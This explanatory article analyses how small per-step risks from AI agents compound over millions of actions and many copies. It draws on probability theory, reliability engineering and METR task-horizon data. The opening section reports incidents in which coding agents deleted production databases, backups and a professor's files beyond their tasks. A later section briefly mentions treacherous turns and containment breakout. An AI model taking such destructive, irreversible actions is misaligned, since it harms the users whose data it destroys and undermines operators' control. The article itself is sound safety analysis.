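# How Small Failure Probabilities Add Up over Long AI Deployments

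## How does a negligible risk per step become a large risk over a deployment?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and a surrounding system carries them out. One way to keep such a program safe is to cap the probability that any single action does serious harm. Even a strict-looking cap of one in a million can allow a large total risk, because an agent may take millions of actions over its working life and a company may run thousands of copies at once. A one-in-a-million risk repeated three million times gives a 95% chance of at least one failure. It is easy to mistake the cap for a guarantee about the whole deployment, or the 95% for a prediction.

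### An agent that can delete data

Suppose an agent tidies a company's file storage by listing files, making backups and deleting what the staff no longer need. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a small version of this job as a test case in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, their study of agents that lose track of earlier safety instructions. A user asks the agent to back up a file of experimental data and then delete it. An agent that skips the backup still completes the task but destroys the only copy.

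A *step* is one action or decision that could cause a failure. For the tidying agent, every deletion is a step, but listing a folder is not, because it is harmless. An *episode* is a run of steps with a start and an end, such as one evening's clean-up. An *irreparable failure* is one that nobody can undo, here the permanent loss of data, so a single one makes the deployment unsafe. The *hazard* at a step is the probability of failing there, given everything that has happened and no failure so far. A *per-step bound* is an upper limit on the hazard at each step. The *lifetime failure probability* is the probability of at least one failure over all steps and all copies of the deployment.

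Whether a deletion is irreparable depends heavily on the systems around the agent. The engineer Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that a file deleted from a local disk with no backup is gone, while controls put in place beforehand can make some losses reversible. In April 2026 a coding agent misread a routine task and deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. In November 2026 a law professor asked an agent to renumber some pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), the professor recovered them only because Dropbox kept earlier versions out of the agent's reach.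 The trade publication Techzine, writing about an agent that deleted a production environment, puts much of the blame on interfaces that allow destructive actions without further checks and on backups that are not isolated from production data.

The lifetime risk depends on which steps are counted. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single uses of an external tool by an agent. Only 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, and an irreversible call is a failure only if it was the wrong one to make. A hazard of one in a million per irreversible call gives a lifetime failure probability of about 0.8% over a million tool calls of this mix, while the same hazard per tool call of any kind gives 63%. Counting only irreversible calls can also miss failures that build up over several steps.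 Shen and colleagues, who count safety-critical opportunities rather than turns of dialogue, note that individually permitted actions can combine into an unacceptable state. For example, an agent might switch off a backup schedule on Monday, which anyone can reverse, and on Friday delete a folder that no longer has a current backup.

Some AI deployments already involve large numbers of steps. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents in five months. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Longer runs also add steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)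 warns that long-running models' persistence gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

### From one step to n steps

To get through n steps safely, the agent must get through the first, then the second given that the first went well, and so on. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write this as a product. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the hazards at successive steps, each averaged over the runs that are still safe at that point, then

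P(no failure in n steps) = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) ⋯ (1 − λₙ).

This is the chain rule of probability and needs no assumption of independence. Now let the steps be independent and equally risky, each with hazard p. Every factor becomes 1 − p, and

P(at least one failure in n steps) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the formula with steps that each succeed 99% of the time. The probability that all of them succeed falls below one half at 69 steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) write in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a system with the same 1% error rate should expect to fail after about 100 steps. Both figures are right, because 69 steps is the median wait for the first error and 100 steps, or 1/p, is the mean.

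When p is small, the lifetime failure probability is approximately 1 − e^(−np). Since ln(1 − p) is never greater than −p, the survival probability (1 − p)^n is at most e^(−np), as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows. The next term in the logarithm is −p²/2, so when p is one in a million, the exponent is off by one part in two million, which is negligible in practice. The risk therefore depends only on the product np. A thousand copies that each perform a thousand deletions carry the same risk as one copy that performs a million, provided the copies fail independently, which they would not if they shared a flaw.

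The *union bound* is cruder but more general. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are dependent. For n steps that each fail with probability p, that sum is np. This is also the average number of failures per run, because averages add whether or not the events are independent. A run with any failures counts as at least one in that average and a run with none counts as zero, so the probability of any failure cannot exceed np.

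With p at one in a million, and independent steps, the figures are these:

| Steps (n) | Union bound (np) | Probability of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 693,000 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |

In the first row, the union bound and the exact figure are nearly equal. At a million steps, the bound reaches 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The exact figure is lower, at 63%, because some deployments have more than one failure. About 37% have no failures, another 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more.

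### How small the risk per step has to be

Someone who starts from the whole deployment has to run the formula backwards. To hold the lifetime failure probability at L over n independent steps, the hazard must be

p = 1 − (1 − L)^(1/n) ≈ −ln(1 − L)/n.

If the limit L on total risk is 1%, the hazard per deletion can be at most about 0.01005/n, where n is the number of deletions. That is about one in 100 million for a million deletions and one in 100 billion for a billion. Dividing 1% by n, as the union bound suggests, gives almost the same limit, is slightly stricter, and does not require failures to be independent. An agent with a hazard of one in a million per deletion reaches a 1% total risk after roughly 10,000 deletions.

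*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability a, the longest task it completes with success rate s has about ln(s)/ln(a) steps. Raising a from 99% to 99.9% looks like a marginal gain on a short test, but it lengthens the task that the model can finish half the time from 69 steps to 693. The paper states that the formula assumes independent steps, constant accuracy and no self-correction, though its own experiments show that accuracy is not constant. For safety, the same proportionality means that a developer whose deployment grows a thousandfold has to cut the hazard per step a thousandfold to keep the lifetime risk the same.

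### Repairable and irreparable failures

The middle column of the table is also the expected number of failures, which is the average count over many deployments of the same kind. After three million steps, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the expected number is three and the probability of at least one failure is 95%. Which figure to use depends on whether someone can repair the damage.

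Suppose the storage keeps old versions of every file and a wrong deletion takes an employee twenty minutes to fix. Three expected failures then mean an hour of work, which the manager can weigh against what the agent saves. The 95% chance of at least one failure doesn't matter here, because occasional failures are expected over millions of deletions. If there are no old versions and the files are the company's only customer records, the manager should plan around the 95% rather than the average count. Further losses may make matters worse, but a single one is enough to mean the deployment was not safe.

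Two agents can have the same expected number of losses but very different chances of any loss. If an agent makes a million independent deletions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly destroying a file, the expected number of losses is one and the chance of at least one is 63%. Suppose a second agent has a bug that stays dormant in 999 deployments out of 1,000 and destroys a thousand files in the remaining one. Its expected number of losses is also one, but the chance of any loss is 0.1%. An insurer that pays per file might charge the same for both agents, but a company that cannot survive one loss should much prefer the second.

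Correcting errors as they occur, where possible, can keep many small errors from causing one large failure. Meyerson and colleagues had language models solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes over a million moves. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. The run finished without a wrong move, although the underlying models make errors at a steady rate. Their system splits the task into single moves and samples answers for each move, counting each sample as a vote, until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. In their simplified analysis, with independent votes and a single competing wrong answer, the wrong answer wins with probability 1/(1 + (a/(1 − a))^k), where a is the chance that one vote is right. At a = 99%, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate per move to about one in 970,000, which still leaves a 64% chance of at least one error in a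 million moves. A lead of four votes reduces the rate to one in 96 million and the chance of an error over the whole run to about 1%.

The votes work because they happen before the move takes effect. The same system could vote on a proposed deletion, but voting after the deletion would only show that it was a mistake. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish a test database, which an operator can reset, from a sent message, which can't be taken back.

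They also give a small model of an agent that can recover from some errors but not others. A run is either clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of returning to the clean state, about 60% survive. The parameters are illustrative and don't come from a real agent. In this model, recovery lowers the risk of irreversible failure to a little under 0.5% per step, but that risk still compounds, and only about 1% of runs survive 1,000 steps.

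### What a per-step bound leaves open

So far p has been the actual hazard, but a per-step bound is only an upper limit on it. If the hazard is at most ε at every step, on every safe history, then each factor in the product above is at least 1 − ε, and the lifetime failure probability is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million and three million steps, this limit is about 95%, but the actual probability could be anywhere from zero up to it. For example, an agent whose storage keeps old versions of files that no command can erase meets the one-in-a-million limit on irreparable loss, and it will never cause such a loss by deleting a file, however long it runs.

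Showing that failure is likely requires a lower limit on the hazard rather than an upper one. Shen and colleagues prove that if the hazard is at least ε at every safety-critical opportunity for as long as the run stays safe, the probability of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. The steps need not be independent, but the lower limit must hold, and they note that the result is "not a theorem that every stochastic agent must eventually violate safety". A hazard that is merely above zero at each step does not guarantee that failure becomes likely, because it may shrink as the run goes on.

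OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents shows how much an upper limit on risk can differ from the outcome. If OpenAI had known only that each run had at most a one-in-a-million chance of an incident at the monitor's highest severity level, that limit would have allowed an average of twenty or more such incidents over tens of millions of runs. At least one incident could have been nearly certain, but the limit would also have been consistent with none. According to IT Brief UK, no real conversation triggered that level in the five months, so either the true rate was well below one in a million or the monitor missed some incidents.

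## Does the argument hold when failures are not independent, over time or across copies?

An AI agent's failures are rarely independent. An agent that misreads an instruction on Monday may act on the misreading all week, and a thousand copies of one model share its flaws. Risk can still compound over time without independence, as long as the chance of failure at each step, given no failure so far, stays high enough. Dependence among copies matters more. If each of a thousand copies has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63% if the copies fail independently, but only 0.1% if they always fail together.

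### Compounding without independence

The chain-rule product for n safe steps, (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) ⋯ (1 − λₙ), applies to dependent steps too. If an agent's hazard is one in a million after every safe history, the figures for independent steps hold exactly, including the 63% chance of at least one failure over a million steps. They hold even if a first wrong deletion would set off a hundred more, because later events can't change the chance of a first failure. For irreparable failures, dependence matters only if a clean record so far changes the hazard at the next step.

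The product also works for units larger than a step, and Shen and colleagues write it for whole tasks. If the file-tidying agent's mistakes cluster, with ten wrong deletions on a bad evening and none on a good one, an analyst can count evenings instead of deletions. The hazard is then the probability that an evening goes wrong, given that all earlier evenings went well.

Shen and colleagues prove a condition under which an agent eventually fails with probability 1. Let hₖ be the hazard at step k given the complete history, and let ε₁, ε₂, … be fixed numbers such that hₖ is at least εₖ on every safe history. The condition is that the sum ε₁ + ε₂ + ⋯ is infinite.

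The proof is short. Let Sₖ be the probability that the first k steps are all safe, with S₀ = 1. A run that is safe through step k − 1 survives step k with probability 1 − hₖ, which is at most 1 − εₖ whatever the history. Averaging over all safe histories gives

Sₖ ≤ (1 − εₖ) Sₖ₋₁.

Applying this n times, and using 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), gives

Sₙ ≤ (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) ⋯ (1 − εₙ) ≤ e^(−(ε₁ + ε₂ + ⋯ + εₙ)).

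If the sum grows without limit, the right-hand side shrinks to zero. The probability of never failing is no greater than Sₙ for every n, so it must be zero. The inequality also shows that, in a deployment of finite length, the probability of at least one failure is at least 95% once the lower limits add up to 3.

This result is related to the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, two classical theorems about infinite sequences of events. According to the first lemma, if the events' probabilities have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen, whether or not they are independent. According to the second, if the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many of them happen.

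The second lemma fails without independence. For example, suppose a single draw makes a system flawed with probability 5%, and a flawed system fails at every step while a sound one never fails. Each step has a 5% chance of failure, so the probabilities sum to infinity, but there is a 95% chance that the system never fails. Instead of independence, Shen and colleagues require the hazard to stay above the lower limits after every safe history. The example violates this requirement because a system that completes one step safely must be sound, so its hazard drops to zero.

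The first lemma is less reassuring than it seems, because "finitely many" failures can still include an irreparable one. By the chain rule, the agent has a positive chance of never failing if and only if the averaged hazards λₖ have a finite sum and none of them equals 1.

### Hazards that fall over time

Two hazards that both fall towards zero show the difference. Suppose the hazard at step t is 1/(t + 1), so that it starts at 1/2 and goes on to 1/3 and 1/4. The chance of surviving step t is t/(t + 1), and over T steps the product is

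(1/2)(2/3)(3/4) ⋯ (T/(T + 1)) = 1/(T + 1).

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the probability of survival falls to about 0.1% after 1,000 steps and keeps approaching zero, even though the hazard per step is by then only about 0.1%.

Now suppose the hazard is 1/(t + 1)², which starts at 1/4 and goes on to 1/9 and 1/16. The chance of surviving step t is 1 − 1/(t + 1)² = t(t + 2)/(t + 1)². Most factors cancel again, and survival over T steps is

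(T + 2)/(2(T + 1)).

The chance of staying safe in this case is 50.05% after 1,000 steps and never falls below one half. The hazards add up to about 0.64, while those in the first case add up to infinity. In Shen and colleagues' counterexample, the hazard declines faster, starting at 1/2 and halving at every step. About 29% of such runs stay safe forever, even though every step carries some risk.

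Failure can be certain eventually but too far off to matter in practice. If the hazard at step t is one in a million divided by t, its sum is infinite, so failure is certain eventually. But the sum grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps, and the chance of failure reaches 50% after roughly 10^301,000 steps, which is longer than any deployment will last. The hazard 1/(t + 1)² has a finite sum, so failure is not certain, yet a quarter of all runs fail at the first step. Anyone planning a real deployment should therefore add up the hazards over its expected length rather than rely on whether the infinite sum converges.

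### A fixed failure rate that nobody knows

The hazard can fall even if the agent's own failure rate stays the same, because each safe step is evidence that the rate is low. Suppose developers release an agent that they think has a 5% chance of containing a flaw. A flawed agent has a one in 50,000 chance of failing at each step, and a sound one never fails. At the first step, the hazard is 5% of one in 50,000, or one in a million. After a million safe steps it is almost zero, because a flawed agent would very probably have failed by then.

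Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this reasoning to explain how regulators can certify aircraft software. If F is the probability that the software has no dangerous fault and p is the hazard of faulty software, then

P(no failure in n steps) = F + (1 − F)(1 − p)^n.

The second term shrinks as n grows but the first does not, so the probability of survival never falls below F. With a 5% chance of a flaw, the total risk never exceeds 5%, however many steps the system takes. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, compare two ways to be 90% sure that a system will get through 10,000 uses without an accident. An engineer can show that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000 per use, or can show a 90% probability that the software has no faults. Only the second would still give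 90% confidence over 10 million uses.

In most cases, however, a rate of exactly zero is hard to defend. A prior distribution, which states how plausible each possible rate is before any evidence comes in, can instead spread belief over small positive rates. A convenient choice is the Beta(1, b) distribution, with density b(1 − p)^(b−1) and an average rate of 1/(b + 1). Averaging the survival probability over it gives

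P(no failure in n steps) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n · b(1 − p)^(b−1) dp = b/(b + n).

After t − 1 safe steps, the hazard at step t is 1/(b + t). When b = 1, every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at first, and the hazard is 1/(t + 1), as in the earlier example. The hazards sum to infinity, so failure is certain in the limit, but the probability of survival falls far more slowly than it does with a known rate. The table compares three systems with a first-step hazard of one in a million, which for the Beta prior means b = 999,999.

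| Steps | No failure, rate known to be one in a million | No failure, unknown rate with Beta prior | No failure, 5% chance of a flaw and otherwise no risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 90.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 50% | 95.0% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005% | 9.1% | 95.0% |
| 100,000,000 | effectively 0 | 1.0% | 95.0% |

The three cases are practically the same over 10,000 steps, so a test of that length could not distinguish them, but they differ enormously over 10 million. As n grows, survival falls towards the probability that the failure rate is exactly zero, which is 95% in the last column and zero in the other two.

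Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give figures that follow the same curve. Under the prior with b = 1, software that has handled 4,602 requests without failing has a 1.0% probability of failure over the next 46 requests, 9.8% over the next 500 and 17.8% over the next 1,000. These results depend heavily on the prior. When Salako and Muhammad fix only the probabilities of three ranges of failure rate and assume the worst case within those ranges, they need roughly ten times as many failure-free requests to support the same three claims.

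The attractive figures in the 95% column rely on a strong claim. Strigini and Povyakalo think developers might achieve fault-free software when a product is inherently simple, though even then nobody can be certain of it. A large language model is far from simple, so the claim of zero risk better suits the controls around an agent, such as storage on which no command can erase old versions.

### Is a stated AI risk a repeated chance or one unknown fact?

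People often state the risk from an AI system as a single percentage for some period, and may be tempted to compound it over a longer one. The LessWrong post *The role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty in quantifying AI-Xrisk* describes an argument its author once made, that if running a certain AI system for one month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, then running it for five years has a chance of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

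In the post, the author withdraws this argument by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness that remains even when the model of the situation is right, as with the toss of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about which model is right. For example, there may be a 5% chance that the system destroys the world on its first day and a 95% chance that it is completely safe. Running it for five years would then carry a total risk of 5%, and surviving the first day would provide nearly all the evidence that it is safe.

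Commenters agreed that the original sum was wrong but disagreed about why. One pointed out that real randomness is not enough for risk to compound. If chance sets a system's values once, when it is first turned on, the risk is random but occurs only once. Another argued that the system doesn't need to be random either. A fixed system might mishandle 1% of all possible questions, and a user who cannot tell which ones faces roughly a fresh 1% risk with each unrelated question. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* applies similar reasoning to ordinary programs. A design fault is permanent, but it causes a failure only when an input triggers it, and nobody knows when such an input will arrive.

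Calling a risk aleatoric or epistemic therefore does not settle whether it compounds. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci) also reviews popular definitions of the two terms that contradict each other. It is simpler to ask what risk the forecaster would give for the second month if the first passed safely. If it is still 5%, and would stay 5% after every further safe month, the hazard is constant and the total reaches 95% in five years. If it is zero, the total stays at 5%. If it is 3%, the chain rule gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or about 7.9%, for the two months together.

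Many published risk estimates probably reflect a large share of doubt about a single fact. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe and experts often fall back on best guesses. Most of what an expert does not know in January about how such systems work will still be unknown in February, so it would be a mistake to count it as a new risk each month.

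The LessWrong post still gives a lot of weight to a roughly constant risk for each second an advanced system runs, for example because the system might break out of its containment. A commenter replied that people should in that case estimate the chance that the system ever becomes dangerous, since they have better intuitions about that. The author defended the rate per second by arguing that operators may want to run a risky system only briefly, and that there is time to prepare if most of the danger lies far ahead.

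A clean record is reassuring only if a flawed system would probably have failed by now. The post mentions "treacherous turns", in which an AI system behaves well until it is in a position to do harm. A safe first month is just as likely with such a system as with a sound one, so the chance of a flaw remains 5%. The total chance of failure is still at most 5%, but all of that risk remains after the first month.

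The cap also applies only to a single, unchanging system. If a developer installs a new model every month, and each has its own independent 5% chance of a fatal flaw, the risk over five years is back at 95%. Successive models that share training methods would probably share some flaws, so the total risk would be between 5% and 95%.

### A thousand copies

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each have a 0.1% chance of an irreparable failure over their lifetime. If the copies fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. If they can only fail together, the chance of any failure is 0.1%, but any failure would involve all 1,000 copies. The expected number of failures is one in both cases.

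Even when each copy's risk is known, the chance of at least one failure can lie above the range of 0.1% to 63%. If exactly one copy in every fleet receives a corrupted file and destroys its customer's data, and each copy is equally likely to receive it, then each copy still has a risk of 0.1%, but the chance of at least one failure is 100%, the figure that the union bound gives.

Reliability engineers have long dealt with similar problems in nuclear plants, where one flaw could disable several backup pumps together. They call this a common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its analysts group components that are likely to share a cause of failure, usually because they have the same task, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Copies of an AI agent have more in common than most pumps do, because they run the same model weights, often with the same instructions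 and tools, and receive the same updates.

The simplest common-cause model, the beta-factor model, divides each component's failure probability in two. A fraction β comes from causes that disable every component at once, and the rest comes from independent causes. (This β has nothing to do with the Beta distribution.) For the 1,000 copies, the model gives these results:

| Share of each copy's risk from common causes (β) | At least one failure | All 1,000 copies fail | Expected failures |
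|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 1 in 10^3,000 | 1 |
| 10% | 59% | 0.01% | 1 |
| 50% | 39% | 0.05% | 1 |
| 99% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |

A small common-cause share barely changes the chance of a first failure, but it raises the chance of losing the whole fleet from practically zero to one in 10,000. A developer who wants to rely on the 0.1% figure has to show that almost none of each copy's risk is independent, because if even 1% is, the chance of any failure is eleven times as high.

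The relevant column depends on the harm. If each copy looks after a different company's only set of customer records, any single failure does irreparable harm to somebody. If the copies back each other up, or vote on each other's actions as in the Towers of Hanoi system of Meyerson and colleagues, the danger is that they all fail together. The NRC warns that uncertain modelling can overestimate the potential for common-cause failure. That error makes a plant with backup pumps look more dangerous than it is, but it makes a fleet in which any single loss counts look safer than it is.

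More detailed models, such as the alpha-factor model, assign separate probabilities to events that disable two components, three components and so on. These fit AI agents better, since a flaw may affect only some copies, such as those working for customers with an unusual file format. But nuclear analysts estimate the parameters from records of past failures, and a newly released AI model has no such record.

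Mixing models from several developers reduces the overlap but does not remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Errors are correlated across models in general, and more strongly when the models share a developer or base architecture, or are individually accurate. Different models may also run on similar infrastructure. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examines user-reported failures in three families of open models, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, and finds that infrastructure and configuration faults dominate in all three. Those failures were mainly crashes and incorrect functions, so they are evidence of shared causes rather than of shared safety failures.

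### Staged release and fleet-wide repair

Copies and steps can be interchangeable in the arithmetic, but a developer has more control over copies because it can release a few, watch them and hold back the rest.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new agent has a flaw, and that each flawed copy has a 10% chance per week of an irreparable failure, independently of the other copies. If the flaw is real and the developer releases 1,000 copies at once, about 100 fail in the first week. If it releases 50 first, about five fail, and there is a 99.5% chance that at least one failure reveals the flaw before the other 950 go out. If none of the 50 copies fails that week, the chance of a flaw drops from 5% to about 0.03%.

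Staging the release cuts the damage by a factor of about twenty, but it hardly changes the chance of at least one failure, which is about 5% on either plan. If even one failure is unacceptable, the first copies have to work where mistakes can be repaired, for instance on duplicated data. A small first stage also won't reveal a flaw that stays hidden until a certain date or a later update and then affects every copy at once.

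Rushby and colleagues argue that aviation relies on a staged process of this kind. Flight tests before certification might amount to only 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights over its lifetime. At certification, certifiers need enough confidence only for the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

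Strigini and Povyakalo calculate the worst-case probability that a system will keep operating safely after a period without failures. If a safety system in a car model has a 50% chance of being fault-free and the fleet runs for a year without a failure, the probability of another safe year with a fleet of the same size is above 80%. This worst-case probability falls toward 50% as the prediction extends further ahead, so the past record of a fleet that grows tenfold in a year soon provides much less assurance.

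A developer can also repair every copy after one of them fails. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of eight weeks of incidents in one continuously running agent system, suggests that one such repair can prevent many failures. The same underlying pattern of silent failure appeared at least 28 times in different parts of the system, and a defence against the mechanism behind a failure protects against the whole class. But incidents took between 13 hours and 60 days to come to light. People looking at the system's output found about 70% of them, and automated unit tests found almost none. If a fault goes unnoticed for 60 days, 1,000 copies that each make 100 deletions a day will make six million deletions before anyone knows there is something to fix.

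A repair does not justify restarting the request count from zero. Littlewood and Wright, cited by Salako and Muhammad, found it more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. On that assumption, a single failure roughly doubles the requests needed to support the claim of a 1.0% risk over the next 46, from 4,602 to 9,229. This caution is especially appropriate when every copy receives the same update, because a mistake in the repair is then a new common cause of failure.

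## Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

Researchers do not yet know whether AI agents fail at a constant rate. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but that would happen whether the hazard stayed constant, fell or rose during a task. Between May 2025 and November 2026, researchers interpreted one body of test results first as a sign of a constant hazard and then as a sign of a falling one, before a proof showed that results of this kind can fit a constant, falling or rising hazard. In experiments that score every step, some kinds of error become more frequent during a run and others do not. Most of this evidence is about agents failing to finish a task rather than doing harm.

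### A half-life for AI agents

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gave agents 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning, and measured how long people took to do the same tasks. It estimated a *50% time horizon* for each agent, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the agent completes in half of its attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first results, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Horizons had been doubling about every seven months.

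Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by one horizon, as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life. If T is the 50% horizon, then

P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/T).

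If an agent fails at a constant rate per minute of human work, a 50% chance of completing one day's work means a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This is the formula for independent, equally risky steps, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Minutes don't convert directly into steps, because an agent might take one risky action or fifty to do what takes a person a minute.

The constant-hazard model predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes, or 25% of the 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The model fit human performance less well. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so under a constant hazard they would complete about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people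 may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the human curve mixed people of different ability.

### A falling hazard

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution:

P(success on a task of length t) = e^(−(t/s)^k).

The scale s stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape k determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard at time t is proportional to t^(k−1), so it is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Each time the elapsed time doubles, the hazard drops by about a quarter if k = 0.6 and doubles if k = 2.

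Hamilton's fitted shape was below 1 for every model. Ord accepted this result and gave up his earlier hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He puts the typical shape for AI agents at about 0.6 and the shape for humans at about 0.37. The table shows how much the shape matters for the same 50% horizon.

| Shape (k) | Hazard during the task | Success at a tenth of the horizon | Success at the horizon | Success at ten times the horizon |
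|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 (humans) | Falls | 74% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.6 (typical AI agent) | Falls | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| 1 | Constant | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | Rises | 99% | 50% | Practically 0 |

A falling hazard makes an agent more reliable on very long tasks but less reliable on short ones, because more of the risk comes at the start. If k = 1, an agent with a ten-hour horizon can complete tasks of almost nine minutes with 99% reliability. If k = 0.6, that length drops to about half a minute.

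These figures depend on the tail of a curve that the data barely constrain. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long. A shape parameter k of 0.6 also would not keep an agent safe indefinitely, because the total hazard up to time t, (t/s)^k, still grows without limit.

### Unequal tasks can imitate a falling hazard

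METR's curve compares different tasks of different lengths and does not follow a single task from beginning to end. A shape parameter below 1 is therefore weaker evidence that an agent's failure rate falls as it works through a task.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a constant 10% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a constant 50% chance. On one-hour tasks the average success rate is (90% + 50%)/2, or 70%. On two-hour tasks it is (81% + 25%)/2, or 53%, and on three-hour tasks it is about 43%. An analyst who treated all tasks as alike would conclude that the agent fails 30% of the time in the first hour, 24% in the second and 19% in the third. The failure rate appears to fall because the longer tasks that still succeed are mostly easy ones. Ord warned of this effect in a footnote to his first paper.

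Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out how far the problem goes. In his model, every task has a difficulty Z that multiplies a common hazard, so that the agent succeeds on a task of length t with probability

p = e^(−Z(t/s)^k).

Here k is the shape of the hazard within a task, and the horizon curve is the average of p over tasks with different values of Z. Zhao proved that a Weibull horizon curve with a fitted shape of 0.6 can come from any within-task shape of 0.6 or more, given a suitable spread of difficulty, so the hazard within each task might be falling, constant or rising steeply. The same result holds for METR's log-logistic curve, with its slope in place of the fitted shape. More data of the same kind would not show which possibility is true, because they all predict exactly the same curve.

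Differences in difficulty can make the fitted shape lower than the true one but never higher, so a fitted shape above 1 would be evidence of a rising hazard in this model.

### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs can supply the missing information. If two runs of a task are independent, both succeed with probability p². In Zhao's model,

p² = e^(−2Z(t/s)^k) = e^(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k),

which is the chance of succeeding once on a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard, the factor is 2. In the example above, the agent succeeds on both of two attempts at a one-hour task (81% + 25%)/2 = 53% of the time, exactly its success rate on two-hour tasks. If the hazard falls within tasks, two short attempts are equivalent to a task more than twice as long. If it rises, they are equivalent to one less than twice as long.

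Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard, and the results for the five most capable agents in the older release all suggested a rising one. Under a constant hazard, an agent would be as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task twice as long. GPT-5 was as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task only about 23% longer (95% interval 9% to 45%).

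The results for the newer release are less clear. Nine of its ten most capable agents had intervals on the rising side in the main analysis. Zhao could test five of them when he compared only runs from different batches, and three of those five still had intervals on the rising side. None did when he used only tasks that METR had timed with human participants, or when he used only tasks with estimated times.

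These findings also rest on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Two runs started together may share a faulty server and so agree more often than independent runs would, which makes a constant hazard look like a rising one. Comparing runs from different batches removes that problem, but not correlation that persists between batches. The findings also require that the spread of difficulty is the same for long tasks as for short ones, that the horizon curve is log-logistic, and that METR did not choose which tasks to rerun in a way that distorts the comparison.

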